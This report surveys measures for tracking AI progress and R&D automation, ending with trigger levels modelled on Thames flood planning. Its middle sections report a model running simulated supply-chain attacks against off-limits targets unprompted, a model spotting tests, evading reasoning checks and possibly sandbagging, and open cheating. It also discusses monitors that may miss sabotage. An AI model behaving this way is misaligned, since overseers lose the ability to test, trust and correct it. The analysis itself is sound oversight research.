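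The choice of measures to watch has held up much better than the measurements themselves. The report recommends tests that add new questions every month, generate questions during the test, or strictly limit access to them. Keeping questions private helps prevent cheating, but scores still approach the maximum as models improve.

### Why the Epoch index shows a steady climb

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with saturation by combining many benchmarks on one scale. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains, a single test can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or a good model from a better one if both score 100%.

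The method gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then finds the values that best fit everyone's scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.3:

| Model's ability | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

Nearly all the change in this benchmark's scores happens between 140 and 160 on the index. Scores on a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 170, would start to rise as these levelled off. The gap between the two difficulties can be estimated from the scores of models that have taken both tests, so the index can continue across several generations of benchmarks.

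On Epoch's scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 scored 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. From o1 to Astra, the best score rose by 25 points in 21 months, or about 14 a year. Epoch also estimates 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The higher figure isn't strong evidence of a recent speed-up, because the two estimates cover different periods and both depend on a few leading models.

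Naam notes a rule of thumb that each five-point gain on this index goes with a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to what METR and the UK AI Security Institute have found. A steady climb on the index can therefore look slow even though it reflects the same progress as exponential growth in the time horizon.

The index's growth rate nearly doubled around the spring of 2024. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can train models intensively in these subjects because a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, which asks models to solve unusual machine learning problems without outside tools, showed no clear acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. A government worried about skills that are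 harder to check, such as persuasion or military planning, should be careful about relying on the index.

Like any other trend, the index can show that progress is continuing at the usual pace, but not how much further AI has to go before it is transformative.

### The best models may not be on the chart

Public charts mostly cover released models. When METR investigated Anthropic this autumn, the company had three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

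Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Mythos, and no other change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's rise in the public data came from catching up with its rivals, which wouldn't advance the frontier.

If outsiders see a model four months after the company does, the public index is about five points behind, or one doubling of the time horizon. That lag is tolerable at the usual pace, but it becomes a serious problem if progress speeds up, because the same delay then hides more progress when a government most needs to know about it.

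Inspectors can narrow the gap between what a company knows and what the public knows, but the company may redact their findings, as Anthropic did with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions, so it could list the important evidence it had to leave out. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust, but they can't tell whether that trust is justified.

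### Tests for dangerous abilities

A minister may care more about whether an AI can break into a power company's network than about its general ability. Testers can examine this directly on a cyber range, a simulated network that an AI can attack without harming anyone.

In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were off limits. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

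This is strong evidence that the newer model can carry out such an attack, at least in a simulation. The increase is harder to interpret because it may mean that Astra is more capable, more likely to ignore its instructions, or both, and each would call for a different response.

OpenAI sorts its models into levels of risk. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, and named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model in September. Anyone watching the levels had about seven months' notice. The levels are a better leading indicator than most benchmarks because OpenAI defines them by the harm a model could do to people. But the company writes the definitions, runs most of the tests and decides which level a model has reached.

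Models can also detect when they are being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's November safety report, which found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading checks on its written reasoning. It scored slightly lower on the more basic biology tests. Zvi worries that it may have been sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, but he has no direct evidence, and small drops between versions are common.

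As models get better at recognizing tests, failure on a test becomes weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model that fails to complete an attack may be unable to do it or may be holding back. Success remains informative, because a model that completes an attack is capable of it, whether or not it recognized the test.

A government that tracks the rate of detected cheating by AI models might not know whether a fall is good or bad news. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious misbehaviour. If a later model shows much less cheating, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to hide it.

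### Computing power and money

Power stations are harder to hide than AI models. Companies usually need more chips and electricity to train larger models, and they have to order both long before the models exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the biggest operating site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts in September. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Sarma and colleagues estimated that the largest training runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

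Spending and power figures do well on several of the tests. They change early, a megawatt will mean the same in 2030 as it does now, and a listed company can't easily invent billions of dollars of spending. They do less well on whether outsiders can see the part that matters. The spending totals include equipment that has nothing to do with AI, and a data centre's power use doesn't show whether the company is training a new model, running experiments or answering customers' questions.

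Even a $1 billion training run is less than 1% of the $725 billion in total spending. A company could therefore spend several times as much on training without visibly changing the total.

The link between computing power and ability can also change. METR credited AI with most of the acceleration at Anthropic and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Anyone watching only training compute would have missed the acceleration. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. Both explanations could be partly right, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without using more computing power to train its final models.

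Inputs are therefore a better guide to what is feasible than to what will happen. If construction stopped, rapid progress would become less likely within a year or two, but continued construction is compatible with almost any date forecasters have proposed.

Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI published the perplexity of its models over time and proposed using it to track the pace of progress. This measure lies between inputs and abilities. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text during the first stage of training, and a lower score is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10, the same as if it were picking at random from ten words.

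Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, falls smoothly as models improve, and no one has to write harder questions every few months. However, it depends on which text the model predicts and how the company splits that text into tokens, so outsiders could compare companies only if all of them used the same secret text. It also leaves out the training that follows pretraining, which has driven much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics. Perplexity could therefore show that progress in pretraining was speeding up, but it could miss later training that made a model far more dangerous.

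### Watching the forecasters

Another proposal is to track the volatility of forecasts themselves. When predicted dates swing back and forth, as the AI Futures Project's did in 2026, it might be a sign that the field is changing in ways its experts don't understand.

A good forecaster's probability should move only a limited amount on average. If she starts at probability *p* and updates correctly, the squares of all her changes, including the last jump to 0 or 1 when the answer is known, should add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*). From 30%, that is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If she goes from 30% to 60%, back to 30%, and up to 60% again, the squares already add up to 3 × 0.3² = 0.27 while the question is still open. One forecaster could exceed that average through bad luck, but if most forecasters do, they are probably overreacting to the news.

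This makes volatility a useful check on forecasters, and anyone can calculate it from published forecasts if the question hasn't changed. But it is a poor indicator of AI progress. Forecasters read the same reports and often revise their forecasts together, and November's revisions came after the acceleration that prompted them. Volatility can also be low because everybody is confidently wrong. The superforecasters who thought AI was very unlikely to win an Olympiad gold medal had no reason to change their forecasts much until the evidence arrived.

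Whether results land above or below forecasts is more informative than how much forecasters revise them. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. Less than two months later, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". If forecasters' ranges are unbiased, about as many results should land above them as below. A long run of results on the same side would show that AI is advancing faster or slower than experts expect, even if none of them will name a date.

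## Which measures would show AI speeding up research and changing the economy?

Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability, because it could start a feedback loop. A company would use its best model to help build a better one, which would then help it build the next one even sooner. If the loop is strong, extrapolating from past trends will underestimate future progress.

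But the loop might be weak. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a new generation of model, and each generation makes the company's research 20% faster. The easy improvements run out, so each generation also needs more research than the one before. The table shows how long each generation takes if that increase is 10% or 30%.

| Extra research needed each time | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
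|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 months | 11.0 | 10.1 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| 30% | 12 months | 13.0 | 14.1 | 15.3 | 16.5 |

In both rows, AI contributes more to research with each generation, but progress speeds up only in the top row. Someone who measured only how much of the research AI was doing couldn't tell the two companies apart.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to track how much AI research is automated, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still supervise the process. It cites researchers who think that better software alone could sustain a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and others who think that automating AI research probably won't speed up progress by itself. One reason for doubt is that researchers need computing power to test ideas, so a million AI systems doing research may achieve little if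 they share the same chips.

### Why a small change in automation can matter a lot

A process can only go as fast as its slowest parts allow, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *a* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process goes 1 / (1 − *a*) times as fast.

| Share of the work AI does instantly | 26% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
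|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with no AI | 1.35× | 2× | 5× | 10× | 20× | 100× |

Automating the first 50% of the work doubles the speed, and so does raising the automated share from 90% to 95%. Real speeds would be lower than those in the table, because AI's share of the work also takes time and computing power. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could automate most research tasks with little effect on progress, and that automating the last bottleneck could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

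Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a bottleneck of this kind. Once Claude was writing much more code, the company's engineers couldn't review it fast enough.

### Tests and trials

Tests of research skills give the earliest warning, because a model has to be able to do a task before a company can rely on it to do so. AI companies already publish scores on many of these tests, and outsiders can run some of them. But most of the tests cover software engineering, and few cover choosing what to research. Chan and colleagues say that such scores can show that automation is getting closer but might not show how far away it is.

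Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. This is strong evidence that AI has become very good at improving code when someone else sets the goal. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster.

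Anthropic has also tested research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen badly, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, this copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement is evidence of better judgement, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the 129 moments were selected for the researchers' mistakes.

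Another of Chan and colleagues' metrics is the amount of computing power needed to reach a fixed score. If that amount halves in a year, efficiency has doubled. This measures progress directly, but it doesn't show whether AI caused the improvement, and a company may have to train extra models to get accurate figures. The metric can also miss a limit on the highest achievable score. Reaching 50% on a test could take less computing power every year while the best possible score stays at 75%.

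A randomised trial is the most convincing way to find out how much AI helps. It compares people working with AI, people working without it and, ideally, AI working alone. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether the programmers could use AI for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

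We can't infer much from that result about today's much better tools, but it is still a good reason not to trust people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. Many programmers also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably left out the tasks where AI helped most. METR decided to change the trial's design. Trials like this will become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

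### Asking researchers and watching them work

Surveys take little effort, and a company can repeat them every few months. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's research on overestimates as one reason.

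Four times as much output also doesn't mean four times as much progress. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But the company would probably never have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so counting the fixes as four years of saved labour would exaggerate their value.

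METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February report on the risks from its models. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. It also said Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make to the report and repeated both criticisms.

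Chan and colleagues suggest supplementing surveys with software that records how researchers spend their time. A shift from writing code to checking code written by AI would be good evidence of automation. The records would also show how much supervision was happening. However, the software couldn't record someone thinking about a problem on the way home, and many employees wouldn't want their employer to watch their screens. An outside organisation could write the software, but the company would have to install it.

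### Staff, chips and salaries

Some of the best evidence could come from ordinary company records. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how many researchers a company employs, how it divides its computing power between activities, and how much of its research budget it spends on computing.

The number of researchers is the easiest of these for outsiders to estimate, because many people list their jobs on LinkedIn. It is also the most likely to mislead. People become more valuable when AI makes them more productive, so a company might hire more researchers until shortly before it could do without them. Differences between researchers may be more revealing, because if those who use AI well become far more productive than their colleagues, the tools are probably helping a lot. However, companies find individual research performance hard to measure.

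How a company divides its computing power is more informative. When a company relies more on AI to do its research, it uses more computing power to run its own models internally. Comparing this with the computing power used to serve customers helps distinguish automation from company growth. Companies already track these figures closely but are reluctant to reveal them to rivals, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect them confidentially and perhaps publish industry totals.

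The share of research spending that goes to computing is simpler to calculate. If a company spends $2 billion on researchers and $6 billion on computing, the share is 75%. As AI replaces researchers, the share should rise. But if chip prices rose by half and nothing else changed, the company would spend $9 billion on computing and the share would rise to 82% without any more automation.

### What does it mean for Claude to "lead" 26% of the work?

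By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90%, but wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

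The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the task while a person directs it closely. At level 4, it "leads", doing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

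Epoch AI admits that its ratings are quite subjective. The report by Sarma and colleagues shows how hard rating can be. Three language models did most of the drafting, while the human researchers gave direction, checked facts and revised, so one rater might say that AI collaborated on the report and another that it led. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used its own models to rate its own work from internal records, including Slack messages.

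An index with a threshold can also jump when the underlying change is smooth. If Claude improved steadily at many similar tasks, those tasks could all cross from level 3 to level 4 within a few months. So the rise from 1% to 26% is good evidence that Claude was doing more of the research, but it doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

The index also doesn't show how much faster the research went. Suppose the percentages are shares of researchers' time, with 26% of the work at level 4, 64% at level 3 and 10% below that. If the level 4 work took no human time and the level 3 work went twice as fast, research would go about 2.4 times as fast. But supervision takes time, and if AI saved only half the time on level 4 work and a tenth on level 3 work, research would go about 1.2 times as fast. METR's estimate that the pace of AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled falls within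 this range, but nobody could have calculated it from the index.

Epoch AI points out a further problem with fixed lists of tasks. An AI doing research might never need to write a memo for its colleagues, and might work in ways that no list of human tasks includes. An index based on such a list could then stay well below 100% even after AI had taken over everything that mattered.

### Can people still supervise the research?

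Six of Chan and colleagues' metrics mainly concern oversight. They could show whether a company still understood and controlled what its AI systems were doing, but they wouldn't show how fast AI was improving.

| What the company measures | What a rise would suggest | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planned sabotage attempts that its checks catch | Better checks | Models told to cheat may behave differently from models that choose to |
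| Bad behaviour in safety tests | More need for supervision | Models may recognise the tests |
| AI's role in big decisions, such as starting a training run | More reliance on AI | Staff may play down how much AI influenced them |
| Defects in work done by AI | Supervision is falling behind | Reviewers may miss unfamiliar kinds of error |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | More need for supervision | Nobody counts the attempts that succeed unnoticed |
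| Actions AI may take without approval | More reliance on AI | Staff may approve everything without looking |

Companies would have to collect nearly all of this data themselves, and publishing it could make them look bad. The metrics are most useful in combination. For example, a rise in AI's influence over big decisions is more worrying if defects in its work are rising too.

Anthropic's September figures show why a low rate of incidents is hard to interpret. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any time in August. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people look at about 50 of them. The low rate could mean that the agents are behaving well or that the monitors are missing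 incidents.

Anthropic also reported that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research, and about 12% of the part used for research driven by AI. These are shares of two different totals, although Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported them as a range of 6–12% for "safety monitoring". Raj notes Anthropic's warning that safety research can take a lot of people's time without using much computing power.

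### Could any evidence settle the argument?

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop for people from AI companies, government and universities. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the participants thought that a runaway acceleration was possible and worth preparing for, and that outsiders needed better data. But they disagreed about how likely the acceleration was, and new data might not resolve that disagreement.

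The participants often misunderstood each other because they had different ideas of how automation would unfold. The report describes four of these ideas, and each implies some evidence that would count against it.

| How automation unfolds | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| **Explosion:** AI does more of the research, progress speeds up, and the remaining bottlenecks soon give way | AI does most of the research for years, but progress doesn't speed up |
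| **Fizzle:** AI does more of the research, but further gains become too hard to find | Progress keeps speeding up long after AI has taken over most of the work |
| **Bottleneck:** AI speeds up some tasks, and the others hold everything back | AI takes over the tasks that were supposed to hold it back |
| **Expanding pie:** progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do | Researchers stop finding anything useful to do |

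People on both sides can explain away evidence against their view. One example at the workshop was AI's difficulty using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could call this a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software and predict that the problem would soon disappear. Scores on the OSWorld test of computer use roughly tripled during 2025, so the optimists were right about this problem, but a sceptic can still reply that the tasks AI learns quickly are those that are easy to describe and score.

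Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI progresses through a sequence of research skills, from engineering to running experiments, having ideas and finally setting a research strategy. The time it takes to master the earlier skills gives some idea of when it might master the last. But when they wrote, there were no good tests for the last two skills, and AI may show little progress on them until shortly before it can do everything. AI's failure to design useful evaluations for METR, a task near the end of this sequence, supports the bottleneck view for now, though Claude's improving choices in research sessions count against it.

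The sides could make their disagreement easier to resolve by saying in advance what they expect. A sceptic might name the research task she expects to hold progress back, and say how sure she is that AI won't be able to do it in two years. Without such commitments, she can always name another bottleneck afterwards, and her opponent can keep saying that the acceleration is about to start.

### Adoption, revenue and jobs

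AI could transform AI research without much effect on anyone else for some time. Some workshop participants thought that a system good enough to do AI research would soon be good at almost everything. Others thought it would need large amounts of data about each new job, or would have to learn by slow trial and error, as people do in drug development. Finding out who is right requires measuring AI's effects on the rest of the economy.

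Surveys of companies are the usual measure of AI adoption, but their results depend heavily on the question asked. The US Census Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about any business function, and the share saying yes rose sharply. A company where one person uses a chatbot to write advertisements also counts the same as one that has automated half its work.

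Usage records are more detailed. Anthropic (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent. It reports that the proportion of projects with signs of AI agents on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, more than doubled after late 2025, and that the estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25% in seven months. The study also measures how complex people's requests are, how much freedom they give the AI and how often it succeeds. Changes in such measures would show whether people were handing over more important work, which a count of users can't. But the records cover only Anthropic's customers, and Claude itself makes many of the judgements.

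Activity can grow much faster than useful output. Programmers saved about a billion changes to code on GitHub in 2025. By the middle of 2026, they and their AI agents were saving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year at that rate, but the output of good software had almost certainly not grown 14-fold.

Revenue is a better measure of usefulness, because customers have to believe that AI is worth paying for. At the end of 2025, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about $30 billion, or about 0.1% of the American economy. If it grew fivefold each year for three more years, close to its pace in 2025, it would reach $3.8 trillion, more than a tenth of the American economy. But revenue can understate the spread of AI, because it stays the same if prices fall by half and people use twice as much.

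Economists look at young workers because companies can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. In August 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. The gap has since widened. This is some of the best evidence that AI is already affecting jobs, but companies had also overhired programmers during the pandemic, and higher interest rates made them more cautious about hiring. The study compared workers within the same companies, which removes some of these effects but probably not all.

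### Productivity and growth

If transformative AI doubles the pace of technological progress, productivity should eventually grow much faster, but the change may take years to detect. Suppose productivity grows by 1.5% a year on average, and typically varies by about 1.2 percentage points in either direction. If the average doubled to 3%, a single year of 3% growth could still easily be luck. Statisticians would need about three years of data to be reasonably confident that the average had changed, and the first estimates are often revised.

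Smaller effects are even harder to see. Multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the cost saving on that work gives a rough estimate of the productivity gain. If AI cut costs by 25% on a tenth of all work, productivity would rise by about 2.5%, or 0.25% a year over ten years. Productivity figures were also slow to reflect the effect of computers. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s.

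GDP growth can also rise without AI making the economy more productive, because building a data centre counts towards GDP straight away, whether or not the AI inside it is ever useful.

In a paper first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed more specific tests for an economic "singularity", a point at which computing causes growth to accelerate sharply. He thought the answer depended mainly on how easily computing could replace other things. Suppose people spend 5% of their money on products that AI makes rapidly cheaper, and the relative price of these products halves five times. If people readily switch to them, the products' share of spending could rise to more than 60%. If people can't easily switch, it could fall to about 1%, because they would get all the AI they wanted for very little and spend the rest on things such as housing and care. (These figures assume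 elasticities of substitution of 2 and 0.5.)

The share determines how much rapid progress in one part of the economy raises overall growth. If output of these products grows by 50% a year and everything else grows by 2%, the economy grows by about 2.5% when their share is 1%, by 4.4% when it is 5%, and by 26% when it is 50%.

Nordhaus therefore looked at whether spending was shifting towards information products, whether computers and software made up a growing share of capital, whether owners of capital received a growing share of income, and whether productivity was speeding up. Most of his tests came out negative. A few quantities were moving in the right direction, but would have needed about a century to reach the levels he associated with a singularity. His data came from before today's AI, so the tests are more useful than his results. They also need careful interpretation, because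 the current boom in data centres raises computing's share of capital even if investors turn out to have wasted their money.

### Do interest rates know something?

Financial markets might react before any of this happens. In January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. Both groups would lend less and borrow more, which would push up rates. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so the three concluded that markets didn't expect transformative AI within about thirty years.

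The argument is clever because the indicator covers both good and bad outcomes and investors lose money if they are wrong. But the signal may be small. Suppose people's consumption normally grows by 2% a year, and they think there is a 20% chance that in ten years it will start growing by 20% a year. In a simple standard model, this raises the 20-year real interest rate by only about 0.9 percentage points. If they were certain, the rate would rise by almost nine points. A 20% chance has less than a fifth of the effect of certainty because people save mainly for the future in which they don't become rich.

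Long-term real rates in the United States rose by about two points in 2022, mostly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Government borrowing and demand for safe investments also affect them, as does heavy borrowing to build data centres, even if the lenders don't expect AI to transform the economy. A one-point rise would therefore be very weak evidence about AI, but a five-point rise without high inflation or a debt crisis would be much harder to explain by other causes.

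Markets may also be wrong. An investor who expects AI to kill everyone has little to gain from a bet that pays out afterwards, and one who bets too early may run out of money before other investors agree with her. Low interest rates are evidence that most investors don't expect transformative AI soon, but investors don't have better information about Anthropic's research than METR did.

### Which measures move first?

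Chan and colleagues say that many of their metrics only record automation after it has happened. But if AI takes over AI research before it changes the rest of the economy, those metrics would still give a finance ministry some warning of the economic changes.

| When it is likely to move | Measures |
|---|---|
| Before AI takes over much research | Tests of research skills |
| As AI takes over research | Time use, use of computing power, AI's permissions, automation indices |
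| When progress itself speeds up | Computing power needed for a fixed score |
| As AI spreads through the economy | Revenue, adoption, hiring of young workers |
| After AI has changed the economy | Productivity, growth, capital's share of income |
| Whenever investors change their minds | Long-term real interest rates |

The order in which these measures would change isn't certain. Companies might stop hiring beginners because they expect AI to improve, and employment would then fall before AI could do the work. If a company kept its best model for its own research, its revenue might hardly change while that research sped up.

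## Can indicators give warning early enough to act?

A minister who knows which measures are likely to move first still has to choose the reading that will prompt a decision, and the right reading depends on how long her response will take. Flood planners have faced this problem for decades, because a new barrier can take a generation to build and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise.

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) describe one approach in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. A planner forms a long-term vision, commits to the actions that make sense now, and sets up a framework for choosing later ones. Planners call the quantities they watch "signposts". A trigger is a preset signpost level at which the planner will make or review a decision. She prepares the matching action beforehand so that she isn't starting from nothing when the signpost reaches that level.

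Suppose a town's sea wall will protect it until the sea has risen by 40 cm. The town doesn't know whether that will happen in 2050 or 2090, but it knows what will go wrong and at what level. It can design a higher wall now and start building when the water reaches an agreed mark.

### London's plan for a rising sea

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, has protected London from storm surges since the 1980s. Its future depends on the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency, England's flood authority, first published in 2012.

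Reeder and Ranger explain in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* that the planners started with the defences instead of a climate forecast. The planners worked out how much water the walls could hold back, when the barrier would fall below its target level of protection, and how far engineers could modify it. They also found that a rise of about five metres would make it hard to protect London in its current form. Then they listed options for dealing with each limit and arranged them into a "route map".

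The planners first tested these options against a deliberately pessimistic rise in extreme water levels of up to 4.2 metres by 2100. Later modelling cut the worst case to 2.7 metres and put the most likely rise at 90 cm. The planners' advice on near-term decisions stayed the same, so they hadn't needed an accurate long-range forecast to know what to do first.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) lists ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. The agency checks them every five years and revises the whole plan every ten. It changes the dates by which the defences must reach a given height, but not the heights. In 2023, the Environment Agency moved two of the main dates:

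| | Original plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose an option for the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have that option in place | 2070 | 2070 |

Under one of the plan's limits, the agency wants the barrier to close no more than 50 times a year on average, because more closures would leave too little time for maintenance. The barrier's designers expected two or three closures a year, and it has averaged six or seven since the mid-2000s, according to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*. A single bad winter can distort the count, though. RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, reports that the barrier closed 50 times in 2013–14 alone, out of about 220 closures in its history. The same report forecasts 50 closures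 a year by 2035.

The agency therefore uses projections of high tides to estimate when the average count will reach 50, instead of waiting for the count to get close. The plan doesn't rely on one forecast of the sea level in 2100, but it still needs a new forecast at every review.

The Thames Barrier also shows how monitoring can give warning too late. A major change to the Thames defences takes an estimated 20 to 30 years, according to GIZ (2024), the German development agency. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* allows 30, from a decision by 2040 to a working solution by 2070. But Greenwich Wire (2026) reports that officials have told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. If the work takes 30 years, a replacement due in 2060 needs a decision by 2030, and one due in 2050 needed a decision by 2020. The report is a second-hand account of what unnamed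 officials said, but if it is right, London may already have missed a decision point despite having one of the world's best-known monitoring plans.

### How early does a trigger have to be?

When an indicator rises at a steady rate, the trigger is easy to work out:

trigger = danger level − rate of rise × response time

The sea at Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, rose by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate, a project that takes 30 years should begin when the sea is about 11 cm below the danger level. If the rate then doubles, the sea will reach that level about 15 years before the project is finished.

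AI time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI can complete half the time, have been doubling at fairly regular intervals instead of rising by a fixed amount. If the horizon doubles every *d* months and the response takes *R* months, the horizon will double *R*/*d* times before the response works. The trigger must allow for all of those doublings:

trigger = danger level × 2^(−*R*/*d*)

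Suppose the danger level is one working month, or 167 hours, and a response takes 20 months. Nobody knows the true danger level, so this one is only an illustration.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Trigger | Have models passed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | 23 hours | Unclear |
| 4 months | 5 | 5 hours | Yes, around November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| 89 days | 6.8 | 1.5 hours | Yes, by August 2025 (GPT-5) |

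At the doubling times that METR and others have measured recently, a response that takes 20 months needed to start in 2025. Models have already passed the trigger for starting it at every growth rate except possibly the slowest. METR's chart can't show whether they have passed that one, because its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A government that began its response in December 2026 would finish in August 2028. METR estimated the horizon at 12 hours in February 2026. From there, it would reach 167 hours in about May 2028 if it doubled every seven months, in May 2027 if it doubled every four months, and in January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days. The response would be about three months late at the slowest of these rates and 19 months late at the fastest.

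### You still need a forecast

Choosing between 23 hours and 1.5 hours as the trigger means choosing a growth rate, so someone who refuses to forecast can't make that choice. Picking a very low trigger to be safe still amounts to assuming that growth will be fast.

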